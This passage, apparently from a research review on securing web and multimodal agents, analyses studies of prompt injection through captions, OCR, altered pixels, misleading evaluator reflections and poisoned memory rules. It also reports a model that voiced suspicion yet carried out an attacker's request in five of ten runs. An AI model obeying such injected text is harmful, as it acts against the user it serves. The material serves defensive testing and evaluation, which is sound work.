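The gap between text and images for GPT-4o depends heavily on one type of attack, GCG, which adds a computed string of odd characters to a request. About 23% of the requests used it. On GPT-4o, these requests succeeded 76.4% of the time as text but 4.9% as images, perhaps because the strings have to reach the model exactly. The results for each type of attack imply that, without GCG, the success rates would be about 23% for text and 8% for images, a ratio of about three. For Claude, the ratio stays at about two.

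The claim that OCR would make injected text more dangerous in an agent is an inference from the study by Balakrishnan and colleagues. They tested whether models would comply with harmful requests from a user, with the hosting service's guardrails switched off, and didn't put any of the text through OCR. An injected instruction may instead ask for something harmless in itself, such as adding a product to a cart, and the model should ignore it because it comes from a stranger. In a real pipeline, the effect of OCR would depend on where the extracted text appears in the core model's input and how the agent's software labels it.

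Still, the inference seems reasonable for models like GPT-4o and Claude, and it agrees with the tests in which a false caption overrode a picture the core model could describe correctly. For Qwen and Mistral, the figures give little reason to expect that removing OCR would help. Separate extraction also helps the defender, because software can scan the extracted words before the core model receives them.

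### Models that read without an OCR module

Removing the OCR module doesn't stop a vision-language model from reading text in images. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, looked for where this reading happens inside five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model pairs of photos, one with its original text and one with the text painted out, and recorded the difference in the model's internal activity. They then removed the main components of that difference while the model answered questions.

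In the Qwen models, the text signal mattered most around the middle of the network for photos of everyday scenes. In Phi-4 and InternVL, it mattered most in the early layers. Removing the text signal cut accuracy on questions about text in photos by 44 to 75 percentage points in the four models with published figures.

The side effects varied. With one setting, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy at counting objects rose from 91.4% to 95.7%, while its accuracy on spatial questions fell by two points. InternVL's accuracy on spatial questions fell from 69.2% to 25.0%. The method might one day let a developer turn off text reading for untrusted photos and leave it on for the rest of the page, but only in some models. Steinberg and Gal didn't test it against attacks, and an agent that couldn't read any text in images would fail many ordinary tasks.

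Pixel attacks can also target models that read documents directly, without a separate OCR stage. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) describes attacks that alter a document's image so that such a model gives false answers to several specific questions about it. These attacks use gradients calculated through the whole model. That calculation may be simpler without OCR, because the attacker works through one model instead of a chain of separate programs.

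### Testing extraction and obedience separately

Few studies follow an attack from the picture to the agent's action, so an assessor will probably have to test separately whether the system extracts the attacker's text and whether the agent acts on it. Some researchers have tested only the second step, by putting the attacker's words directly into the system. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, did this with simulated kitchen robots. They imagined an attacker who leaves a printed notice on a counter, but the robots' software had no OCR, so they added the notice's text to the robots' list of observations.

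Nagaraja and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound, since real OCR would garble some of the notices. The bound applies only to the wordings they tried, because a different notice might succeed often enough to make up for the OCR errors. They also ran each attack only five times, using GPT-4o-mini.

*PP3D* (2025) used a similar shortcut to test a browser tool that detects manipulative web pages from their images and extracted text. It calculated pixel changes to fool the image side of the detector, but simulated the effect on OCR by editing the extracted text directly. The test therefore measures how the detector handles faulty text, but not whether an attacker could make the OCR system produce it.

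An assessor can fill that gap by first running attacked images through the agent's own resizing and extraction software and recording how often the attacker's text comes out intact. For pixel attacks, the assessor should count false prices and names as well as instructions. Then, as with captions, the assessor inserts the same text where the agent normally puts extracted words and records how often the core model acts on it. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of the attack's overall success rate.

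The estimate assumes that the text the extractor delivers is as persuasive as the text it loses. This may be wrong, because short, plain instructions probably survive extraction better than long ones. The estimate also leaves out any effect the image has on the core model through the screenshot. A smaller set of complete runs, with the real images and every component enabled, would show how far off the estimate is.

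## Testing evaluators and value functions

Captioners, text extractors and screen parsers work before the core model chooses an action. Evaluators and value functions work afterwards, and builders add them to catch the core model's mistakes. In tests by Wu and colleagues, these components lowered the attack success rate by 5 or 6 percentage points when the attack couldn't reach them, and raised it by 5 to 7 points when the attack could. These differences are small for a benchmark of 200 tasks, so statistical uncertainty matters more here than it did for captioners.

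### How a reflexion agent decides

The design comes from *Reflexion* (2023), which uses separate models to attempt the task, score the attempt and write the reflection. Wu and colleagues tested a version for web agents from *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In the set-up they tested, the evaluator gives the verdict and writes the reflection, so one false caption in its input can affect both.

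Wu and colleagues tested a version for web agents that Pan, Zhang and colleagues described in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024). In this set-up, the evaluator gives the verdict and writes the reflection, so one false caption in its input can affect both.

Pan and colleagues built two kinds of evaluator. In one, a vision-language model receives the user's request, the list of actions and a screenshot, and gives its reasoning and a verdict. In the other, a captioner describes the screenshot in detail, and a language model judges the attempt from the description, the request and the actions. On WebArena, the mostly text-based benchmark that VisualWebArena extends, the GPT-4V evaluator agreed with the benchmark's own scoring 80.6% of the time, and a captioner combined with GPT-4 agreed 82.1% of the time. With the GPT-4V evaluator and up to three rounds of reflection,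 an agent's success rate rose from about 16% to 20%.

The evaluator therefore got about one verdict in five wrong before anyone attacked it. Preliminary results suggested that rejecting a good attempt did more harm than accepting a bad one, because an agent that repeats a task it has already finished nearly always spoils the result. An attacker can thus hurt the user just by causing false rejections, and the attack success rate won't reflect this damage.

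The evaluator's inputs also affect which attacks can reach it. In most of their experiments, Pan and colleagues gave the evaluator only the last screenshot, since earlier ones didn't seem to improve its verdicts. An altered photo that the agent saw only early in the attempt would never reach this evaluator. The evaluator in Wu and colleagues' agent receives the whole attempt, so the photo could reach it. An evaluator may also contain its own captioner. Pan and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning an open-weight Qwen model on 1,263 screenshots with descriptions, and a map of that agent needs an extra arrow from the page to this second captioner.

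### How a tree search agent decides

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, describe the search agent that Wu and colleagues attacked. At each step, the core model generates 20 responses, and the agent keeps the most frequent actions among them, up to a limit called the branching factor. It tries these actions in the browser, and the value function scores the pages they lead to. The search continues from the most promising page until a score passes a threshold or the budget runs out. The agent then commits to the best page it found. The search depth is the number of actions the agent looks ahead.

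The value function is a prompt to GPT-4o that contains the request, the screenshots so far, the previous actions and the page's address. The model judges whether the task is complete (1 point), incomplete but on track (0.5) or a failure (0). The software collects 20 such judgements, $v_1$ to $v_{20}$, and takes the average:

$$v=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} v_i$$

On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the agent succeeded 28.5% of the time with a single judgement per page and 37.0% with the average of twenty. Averaging helps because it cancels random errors. If a false caption pushes every judgement in the same direction, averaging won't cancel that push and may even help the attacker. Suppose two pages deserve the same score, a false caption adds 0.1 to every judgement of one of them, and single judgements vary with a standard deviation of 0.4. The page with the false caption scores higher about 57%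 of the time with one judgement each and about 79% of the time with twenty, because averaging reduces the random variation but not the added 0.1.

The search carries out candidate actions before it scores them. Koh and colleagues warn that some actions, such as placing an order, are hard to undo, and suggest using a classifier to keep the search from trying them. An attacker who wants an upvote or a comment may also succeed as soon as the search tries that action on a live site, even if the value function then gives it a low score. A benchmark that resets its sites and checks only their final state can miss this harm.

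### Results with clean and attacked checkers

Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o with captions for both agents, partly to limit the cost of API calls. The reflexion agent could make at most two attempts. The tree search agent considered three actions at each step and looked one action ahead.

Attacked components received the false caption, and clean ones received the true caption. In the table, "checker" means the reflexion agent's evaluator or the tree search agent's value function.

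| Who receives the false caption | Reflexion agent, ASR | Tree search agent, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Core model, in the base agent without a checker | 31% | 31% |
| Core model only | 25% | 26% |
| Core model and checker | 36% | 38% |
| Checker only | 8% | 8% |

The third row is realistic for a builder who sends the same captions to every component. The second row applies only if the checker receives no content from the attacker, or at least isn't fooled by the attack. An agent may fall between the two. The value function that Koh and colleagues describe for GPT-4o receives screenshots but no captions, so a captioner attack wouldn't give it the false caption, though the altered photo could still appear in the screenshots.

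Wu and colleagues conclude from the last row that an evaluator is harder to attack than a core model. That may be true, but the captions were a poor test of it. The target texts they list are false descriptions or instructions to an agent that is about to act, while an evaluator judges an attempt that has already ended. Captions written to influence a verdict might work better, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks could produce different results.

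### Two ways to fail in a reflexion agent

We can use the reflexion agent's figures to separate the harm caused by wrongly accepted attempts from the harm caused by retries. All numbers below are percentages of tasks.

| | Clean evaluator | Attacked evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial first attempts | 31 | 31 |
| Of these, accepted | 18 | 21 |
| Of these, rejected | 13 | 10 |
| Reflections that promote the attacker's goal | 0 | 6 |
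| Adversarial second attempts | 7 | about 15 |
| Final ASR | 25 | 36 |

With a clean evaluator, adversarial first attempts that get through account for 18 points and second attempts add 7, for a total of 25. With an attacked evaluator, first attempts account for 21 of the 36 points, so second attempts must supply about 15.

The attack therefore raised the final rate by 11 points over the clean evaluator, with 3 points coming from wrongly accepted attempts and 8 from retries. A defender who measures only how often the evaluator accepts bad attempts would miss the 8 points that came from retries.

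Some of these retries turned a harmless first attempt into an adversarial one. The attacked evaluator rejected 10 points of adversarial attempts. Even if all of those led to adversarial retries, about 5 points of adversarial retries must have followed harmless attempts. In those tasks, the agent would have been safer without an evaluator.

Misleading reflections can't explain all 15 points from retries either. They occurred in 6% of tasks, so at least 9 points came after reflections that didn't promote the attacker's goal. The core model still had the false caption in its input on the second attempt, so it had another chance to follow it.

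The published weights don't show how many harmless attempts the evaluator rejected, a number that would help explain the rise. If retries went wrong 31% of the time, as first attempts did, seven points of adversarial retries would require roughly 23 rejections per 100 tasks, and 15 points would require roughly 48. To reach 48, the attacked evaluator would have to reject more than half of the harmless attempts. If it rejected far fewer, retries must have gone wrong more often than first attempts did. Testers should log every verdict, because excessive rejection and harmful retries call for different repairs.

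Attacking only the evaluator isolates the effect of its reflections. The core model had true captions, so its first attempts would rarely have advanced the attacker's goal. The evaluator rejected some valid attempts and wrote reflections that promoted the attacker's goal in 9% of tasks, and the agent achieved that goal in 8%. If nearly all of these successes came after such reflections, the core model acted on about eight in nine of them, whereas it had acted on only about a third of false captions.

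A reflection may be more persuasive than a caption because it reaches the core model as advice from within the agent, whereas a caption describes something on the page. GPT-4o's resistance to instructions in page content might not apply to text from its own evaluator. The evidence is about 18 reflections, assuming 200 tasks, and a few of the 16 successes could have been accidental. Running the agent without an attack and scoring it against the attacker's goals would show how many accidental successes to expect.

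### Why a wider search gives an attacked value function more to choose from

A value function only scores actions, so an attack on it can only change which action the search selects. When the core model was also under attack, attacking the value function raised the attack success rate from 31% to 38%. The core model proposed adversarial actions more often, and the value function was likely to give them higher scores, so the search could select an adversarial action that was only the core model's second or third choice.

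The number of candidates matters because the search needs only one adversarial action among them. Suppose each candidate serves the attacker with probability $p$, independently of the others. With $b$ candidates, the chance that at least one serves the attacker is

$$1-(1-p)^b.$$

If each candidate action independently has a probability $p=0.1$ of being adversarial, the chance that at least one is adversarial is 10% with one candidate, 27% with three and 41% with five. A value function that the attacker fully controls would select an adversarial action whenever one is present. A perfect value function would select one only if all $b$ candidates were adversarial, which happens with probability $p^b$, or 0.1% with three candidates. Adding candidates therefore lowers the risk of an adversarial action when the value function is good, but raises it when the value function is compromised.

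Real candidate actions aren't independent, because the search removes duplicates. Even when a core model assigns one action a very high probability, it must still supply other, less likely ones. Wu and colleagues use this to explain the 8% success rate of attacks on the value function alone. A core model with true captions might never rank the attacker's product first, but the product is on the page, so clicking on it may appear among the alternatives.

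Wu and colleagues tested a narrow search. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, looking one action ahead with three candidates raised the benign success rate only from 24.5% to 26.0%, a difference of three tasks in 200. Five candidates raised it to 32.0%, and five candidates with a depth of five raised it to 37.0%. A builder who wants search to be worth running will probably choose a wider search than Wu and colleagues attacked.

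The incentive has grown since. *WebOperator* (2025) reports that its more elaborate search agent, also running on GPT-4o, succeeded on 24.4% of WebArena tasks with a budget of 5 search steps, 42.7% with 10 and 54.6% with 20. Wu and colleagues do not report an attack success rate for searches of this size. The reasoning above suggests that the rate would exceed 38% for a wide search with an attacked value function, but a clean value function might also block more attacks than it did in the narrow search.

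### How strong the evidence is

Accounts of the experiment disagree about the relative changes in attack success rate. The abstract of the ICLR paper reports a 15% increase from attacking the evaluator and a 20% increase from attacking the value function. The introduction gives 20% for the evaluator, but the published rates rise from 31% to 36%, which is a 16% increase. For the clean evaluator, the introduction reports a 23% reduction, and Wu and colleagues report 22% in the abstract of an earlier workshop version, but the published rates fall from 31% to 25%, which is a 19% reduction. Rounding may account for some of these discrepancies. Differences in percentage points avoid the problem and are easier to check.

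Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for this kind of comparison. When each task scores 0 or 1, a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ tasks has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If Wu and colleagues ran all 200 tasks in each configuration, the base agent's 31% has a standard error of 3.3 points. For two independent sets of runs, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares of their standard errors, or about 4.7 points. A difference needs to be about twice its standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level.

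Using the same tasks for both agents makes the comparison more precise, because it removes the part of the variation in how hard tasks are to attack that affects both agents alike. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of a single rate, which would be about 3.3 points here.

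| Comparison | Difference, in points | Divided by unpaired error | Divided by paired error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base agent to clean evaluator | −6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Base agent to attacked evaluator | +5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Base agent to clean value function | −5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Base agent to attacked value function | +7 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Clean to attacked evaluator | +11 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Clean to attacked value function | +12 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

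There is fairly strong evidence that it matters whether an attack reaches the checker, since the last two comparisons pass either test. There is much weaker evidence that adding a checker changes the rate from 31%. Of the four comparisons with the base agent, only the one with the attacked value function passes, and only narrowly. All four differences go in the expected direction, but they share one base rate. If its true value were 28%, the checkers would look more harmful when attacked and less helpful when clean.

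Wang's rule is an average over ordinary language model tests, and the reflexion agent allows a more specific calculation. Suppose its first attempts were the same runs as the base agent's. The two agents then had the same outcome on every task where the evaluator accepted the first attempt, and could differ only after a rejection. Let $u$ be the share of tasks where only the base agent fell for the attack and $w$ the share where only the reflexion agent did. The paired standard error is

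$$\sqrt{\frac{u+w-(w-u)^2}{n}}.$$

If all 7 points of adversarial retries with the clean evaluator followed adversarial first attempts, $u$ is 6%, $w$ is zero and the standard error is 1.7 points. If they all followed harmless first attempts, $u$ is 13%, $w$ is 7% and the standard error is 3.1 points. The 6-point drop is therefore between 1.9 and 3.6 standard errors, so its statistical significance is at worst borderline. By the same calculation, the 5-point rise with the attacked evaluator is between 1.4 and 3.2 standard errors. Results for each task would determine the exact values.

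All these calculations treat the tasks as independent. Wu and colleagues wrote the attackers' goals from templates, and tasks with similar goals may succeed or fail together. If they do, the effective sample is smaller than 200. In one reading test where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error. The effect here is unknown and could be much smaller.

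The results also cover only one 2024 core model, GPT-4o. It resisted most of the false captions, so an attacked checker could still make things worse. The checker could do less additional harm if the core model already followed nearly every false caption. A model that ignored the captions might still act on a misleading reflection.

### Attacks on judges that look at images

The false captions in Wu and colleagues' tests reached the evaluator as text. An attacker can also target an evaluator through the images it scores. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) altered images to raise the scores that vision-language models gave them. Some models scored how well an image matched a written description, and others scored how safe it was.

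Their attack calculates pixel changes that make an open model answer "yes" to a series of simple questions about the content the attacker wants it to see. In attacks on the safety judges, this content was a harmless scene unrelated to the real image. The attack also moves the model's internal representation of the image towards those of high-scoring images. The limit on pixel changes was 8/255, half of what VWA-Adv allows. Aiming for a single "yes" worked better than aiming for a top score written in digits, probably because the changes had to control only one token.

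Wang and colleagues tested three types of judge. One uses the probability that the model answers "yes" to an overall question, another combines the model's answers to many small questions, and the third uses a rating that the model writes. The table gives the average increase on a scale of 0 to 100, with a range where the study used several judges of the same type. Each setting had 750 images, and the safety results are for unsafe images from the HADES dataset.

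| Judge type and task | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes", match to description | 35.6 | 13.6 |
| Many small questions, match to description | 9.2–10.7 | 8.7–14.3 |
| Written rating, match to description | 0.7–4.0 | 11.2–13.0 |
| Probability of "yes", safety | 21.0–24.7 | 28.1–39.8 |
| Many small questions, safety | 1.0 | 16.8 |
| Written rating, safety | 2.2–5.9 | 43.7–55.4 |

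Random noise changed the match scores by less than one point, so the increases came from the calculated changes, not from a general sensitivity to altered pixels. No type of judge reliably resisted the attack. LLaVA's written ratings barely moved, but Qwen's rose more than any others on the safety task. Starting scores also affected how much ratings rose. LLaVA's written ratings for match to a description began between 84 and 89, which left little room to rise, whereas one Qwen safety rating climbed from 28 to 83.

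The attacks transferred well to larger models of the same family. Images built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA raised the 13-billion version's scores by 1.4 to 13.4 points, depending on the judge. Images built on the 7-billion Qwen raised the 32-billion version's scores by 3.6 to 11.4 points. Specialised safety judges derived from these open models were also vulnerable. The attacks raised PerspectiveVision's scores by 34.1 points and LLaVA-Reward's by 26.9. Fine-tuning an open model into an evaluator is therefore unlikely to protect it by itself.

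Transfer to GPT-5 was negligible. The three match scores rose by 0.02, 0.22 and 0.70 points out of 100. Increases this small would rarely change a decision and could be noise, although Wang and colleagues present them as successful deception of a commercial judge. The result is weak evidence about other attacks on GPT-5, since transfer rates vary greatly with the method.

The study tested image scoring, not agents. Its judges received the whole altered image, while an agent's evaluator usually receives it as a small part of a screenshot. The attacker also knew the description or safety policy that the judge would apply, whereas a seller doesn't know the user's request, though they may be able to guess what kind of product the user wants. Higher scores correspond only to an evaluator wrongly accepting a result. The study doesn't show that altered pixels can make an evaluator write a misleading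 reflection, which would feed into the retries that caused most of the damage in Wu and colleagues' tests.

Raising a value function's score matters only if it changes the ranking of the candidates. If the altered photo appears on all the pages under comparison, it may raise every score without changing the ranking. The attacker has a better chance when clicking on the listing opens a page with a large version of the photo, because the other candidates' pages won't contain it. Raising that page's score by a few points could put it first when the scores are close, but wouldn't be enough to get an obviously wrong action chosen.

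### Running the test on another agent

A good minimum is to test the four configurations in the first results table, a run without any attack, and a set of attacks written for the checker itself. The run without an attack should be scored against both the user's goal and the attacker's. If the checker receives images, the tester should also alter the pixels to target the checker, since swapping captions won't show whether altered images can fool it.

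For a reflexion agent, the tester should log the outcome of the first attempt, the verdict, the reflection and the outcome of the second attempt, for harmless attempts as well as adversarial ones. For a tree search agent, the tester should log every candidate action and its score, to show whether the core model failed to propose a good action or the value function failed to select it. The tester should also record any lasting change the search makes to the site while trying actions that it later rejects.

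Detecting a difference as small as those in Wu and colleagues' tests requires many tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 31% to 36%, a tester would need about 1,400 tasks per configuration with unpaired runs. With paired runs, the tester would need about 670 tasks by Wang's rule of thumb.

Running each task several times can reduce that number. Wang found that, in paired comparisons, the randomness of a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, a typical pair of models had to differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level with one paired run, but by only 2 to 4 points when the scores were averaged over many runs. Miller advises against trying to reduce this noise by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of its output. Lowering it changes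 the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between tasks. Testers should use the temperature the agent will have in service.

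## Deciding whether a reflection step helps or hurts

In Wu and colleagues' tests, an evaluator seemed to lower attack success slightly when it received clean captions and raise it slightly when it received false ones. Other studies appear to contradict one another. In one, agents that reflected on their attempts mostly resisted attacks best. In another, asking models to check their own answers made no difference to one model and may have made a second worse. In a third, reflection helped turn the attacker's input into a lasting fault.

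Researchers disagree partly because they use "reflection" to mean different things. It can be a critique followed by another try, a prompt that tells a model to double-check its answer, or a summary of past tasks that an agent stores as rules. Longer reasoning before an answer can serve a similar purpose. The attackers studied also had very different levels of access, from that of an ordinary user to the ability to write into an agent's own reasoning.

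### Three agent designs under the same attacks

At the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, Zhou, Wu and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, presented HAM3, a collection of attacks on systems in which several agents work together. Their system had a coordinating agent, six specialists for jobs such as detecting objects, and 13 tools. It answered questions about pictures, from a set of 5,984 picture-question pairs. They built it in three versions:

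- ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and the result of each action feeds into the next piece of reasoning.
- Plan-and-Solve writes a whole plan first and then carries it out.
- Reflexion critiques its own attempt and tries again.

In one attack, the attacker inserted misleading instructions into the agents' intermediate reasoning. In another, the attacker could only alter the picture, for example by adding text to it. The success rates cover only questions the system answered correctly without an attack.

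| Core model | Reasoning attack: ReAct | Plan-and-Solve | Reflexion | Image attack: ReAct | Plan-and-Solve | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.3% | 69.2% | 61.7% | 57.7% | 46.8% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 73.2% | 64.0% | 56.5% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 42.0% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 71.3% | 61.0% | 53.3% | 53.5% | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| o1-mini | 71.5% | 51.7% | 45.2% | 46.3% | 31.7% | 33.7% |
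| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 48.7% | 52.2% | 41.8% | 29.5% | 43.0% |

Under the reasoning attack, Reflexion had the lowest rate with four of the five models. If each test used the full question set, each rate is based on roughly 3,600 questions, so gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear that the critique causes Reflexion's gains. Plan-and-Solve has no critique, yet with Qwen2.5-VL-7B it beat ReAct by 9 points, compared with Reflexion's 17. Reflexion beat Plan-and-Solve by about 7 points with four models but trailed it by 3.5 with GPT-4o. A Reflexion agent also gets another attempt, which may explain some of its lead. To isolate the value of the critique, a tester would have to give the other designs a second attempt without a critique.

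The image attack is much closer to what a seller could do, and Reflexion never beat Plan-and-Solve against it. With GPT-4o, Reflexion was the most vulnerable of the three designs. That result needs some caution because, in the same set-up, changing both the picture and the text succeeded less often (34.5%) than changing the picture alone (43.0%) or the text alone (42.7%), which is hard to explain.

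The reasoning attack assumes access that a seller doesn't have. An outsider could try something similar by writing page text in the style of a model's own thoughts, but *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports that the effect of this styling depends on the target model. Zhou and colleagues also didn't aim the attack specifically at the critique. The 61.7% is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who knows that a reviewer will read the attempt and writes for that reviewer.

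### Checking an answer with the attacker's text still in view

In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Zhaohui Wang (2026) planted false facts, preferences, instructions and personas in text-based systems that use tools. Wang measured contamination, the share of answers that reflected the planted content. One defence was a self-check prompt that told the model to verify its answer before giving it. The planted text stayed in the model's input during the check.

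| Model | Contamination without the prompt | With the prompt | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 75% | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 80% | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 80% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 55% | 20 |

The rise on Claude Sonnet 4, from 14 runs to 16 out of 20, could easily be chance, although Zhaohui Wang describes the prompt as actively harmful on that model. The improvement on Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 20 runs to 16, is also inconclusive, and only Gemini's improvement is large enough to stand out.

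The 100 runs on GPT-4o-mini provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they consist of four scenarios repeated 25 times each at temperature zero. The study published seven contamination rates for this model, one for each defence and one for no defence. Six of them are exact multiples of 25%, as we would expect if each scenario nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. The unchanged 75% may therefore mean only that the prompt did not prevent contamination in any of three scenarios. That is a good reason not to rely on such a prompt, but it is too few scenarios to estimate how often the prompt fails.

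In a second experiment, the check ran in a separate call that didn't include the planted text. Contamination fell on all eight models tested, from 54% to 31% of runs overall and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4o-mini. The two experiments have different baselines, so they aren't a direct comparison of the two kinds of check, but the direction matches the results for evaluators with clean and false captions.

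A clean input helps only if the checker has something to check the answer against. Zhaohui Wang found that separate checks worked best on false facts and less well on planted preferences. A model's training data covers which country Paris is in, but not which brand a user should prefer or how many miles a used motorbike has done. Comparing answers with trusted reference answers left contamination at 10% or less on seven of the eight models. A shopping agent rarely has such references, because its main source of information about a listing is the seller.

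### Reflection that writes lasting rules

Some agents reflect across tasks by reviewing past conversations, summarising them as general rules, and storing the rules for later use. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) attacked this process with an ordinary user's access. In each subject, they gave the agent ten unusual problems with solutions meant to be right for those problems but wrong for typical ones, along with warnings of severe consequences. The agent drew a general rule from these cases and misapplied it to ordinary tasks.

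With GPT-4o as the core model, the attack succeeded on 59% of 350 maths questions, 52% of 350 medical questions and 72% of 114 tool-use tasks. On the tool-use tasks, the attack was meant to waste resources, and one agent's average number of steps rose from about 1.2 to 2.9.

Wang, Lou and colleagues also changed what the agent did with the cases:

| What the agent does with the cases | Maths | Medicine | Tool use |
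|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises them as rules | 59% | 52% | 72% |
| Keeps them without summarising | 47% | 34% | 65% |
| Searches for more varied cases before storing a rule | 37% | 27% | 46% |
| Has independent agents debate the rule before storing it | 29% | 21% | 31% |

Summarising added 7 to 18 points, so reflection did make the attack more effective. But the attack kept most of its effect without reflection, which suggests that keeping strangers' cases in memory is the larger problem. The most effective defence was also a form of reflection, in which several agents debated the rule.

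An auditing model that screened inputs and memories for harmful or false content did less well. It cut success on maths questions from 59% to 40%, while four older attacks fell below 15%. The new attack was built to pass this kind of check, since nothing in the cases was supposed to be false. (In practice, one of the published medical examples includes a wrong diagnosis.)

More capable models were not safer from this attack. It succeeded about 30% of the time against GPT-4o-mini in all three subjects, well below its rate against GPT-4o. It also cut GPT-5.4's maths accuracy in OpenClaw from 99% to 29%. However, the attack had little effect when its cases made up only a small share of the batch under review. A shop's agent that learns from thousands of customers would therefore be harder to mislead than a personal assistant that a single attacker can keep talking to.

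### Longer reasoning inside one model

A model can also check itself by reasoning for longer before it acts. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted a variety of attacks better when they used more computation for reasoning. In many cases the attack success rate approached zero, though there were important exceptions.

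In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) extended this to 12 open models. They controlled how long each model reasoned by cutting it off at a limit or prompting it to continue. As they raised the limit for QwQ-32B from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that the model ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of harmful requests from users barely changed.

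Their explanation is that the prompts told the models not to follow instructions in the data, and longer reasoning gave the models more room to notice and apply this rule. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, also found that strengthening the instructions was the most effective single defence it tested, although the effect on ordinary tasks varied between models. If this explanation is right, longer reasoning should help more against misdirection than against illusioning. A false price in a caption breaks no rule, so the model can only catch it by finding conflicting evidence.

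Two studies of harmful requests, neither involving hijacked agents, suggest that the content of the extra reasoning matters more than its length. Fortune (2025) described an attack that fills a model's reasoning with harmless material before the harmful request. Its success rate rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to 51% at natural lengths and at least 80% with extended reasoning. In *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025), the model paused as it wrote to check its own output for safety, and more checks meant fewer successful attacks on three open models.

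Agents add a complication because they may call tools while still reasoning. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues simulated this, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls 100% of the time with a limit of 100 tokens and about 87% of the time with 8,000. Each additional call adds to the risk. If every call had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, 14 calls would give a 13% chance of at least one unsafe call. The models had no real tool-calling ability, so this is only preliminary evidence about agents that can call tools.

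Longer reasoning also made planted instructions more likely to appear in the reasoning text. With R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases where the reasoning contained none fell from about 90% to below 20%. Wu, Xiang and colleagues consider this a minor concern for prompt injection, because the attacker cares about the final output. It could matter more in a compound agent that passes the core model's reasoning to an evaluator, since the evaluator would also receive the attacker's instruction.

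Having the model reason for longer adds no new component for an attacker to target, but the same model still works from the same input with the same blind spots, and it produces no verdict that other software could enforce. A separate checker can run on a different model, receive less of the attacker's content and block an action, but it is also another component that can be attacked.

### Training a model to reflect on its mistakes

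A self-check prompt relies on whatever skill the model already has. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to train that skill. They inserted malicious instructions into records of completed agent tasks and sampled the agent's next actions, which sometimes followed those instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote a reflection that identified the planted instruction and explained why the correct action was better than the ones the agent had proposed. They trained the agent to produce this kind of reasoning followed by the correct action.

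They tested the agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of text-based agents that use tools:

| Core model | ASR before training | ASR after | Benign success before | Benign success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.59% | 1.26% | 28% | 37% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.85% | 0.84% | 58% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.97% | 1.05% | 61% | 52% |

The attack results cover 949 runs per agent, so the reductions are well beyond chance. The effect on ordinary work is less certain, because the benign rates are consistent with a total of only 97 tasks. If so, Llama completed nine more tasks with reflection, and the Qwen models completed seven and nine fewer.

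A further test indicates which part of the training mattered. On a different benchmark, an attacking model trained against each version of Qwen3-8B. It eventually succeeded 17% of the time against the fully trained agent and 60% of the time against a version trained without any reflections. Against a version that had learned to restate the goal and identify the planted instruction, but not to compare its own bad actions with the correct one, it succeeded 65% of the time. Teaching the model to look for an attack was therefore not enough, which may help explain why self-check prompts are so unreliable.

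In the second test, Wang, Li and colleagues switched off the trained agent's reasoning. Attacks on it in AgentDojo then succeeded 14.33% of the time, up from 1.05% and close to the rate for the untrained model. The agent therefore needed to write out its reflection each time, but it used fewer reasoning tokens than before training, an average of 370 compared with 452.

This is the strongest evidence here that reflection can protect an agent even when it reads the attacker's text, but it covers only small models and instructions planted in text. Nobody has shown that the training would help an agent reject a false caption that contains no instruction.

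### Stopping or trying again

A correct critique doesn't help if the agent carries on anyway. Embrace The Red's security blog post *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* describes ten runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 voiced suspicion or doubt every time but still did what the attacker wanted in five. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Yuhang Wang (2026) cut attack success from 48.3% to 10.8% by making agents halt when their critic raised a flag, instead of only logging it.

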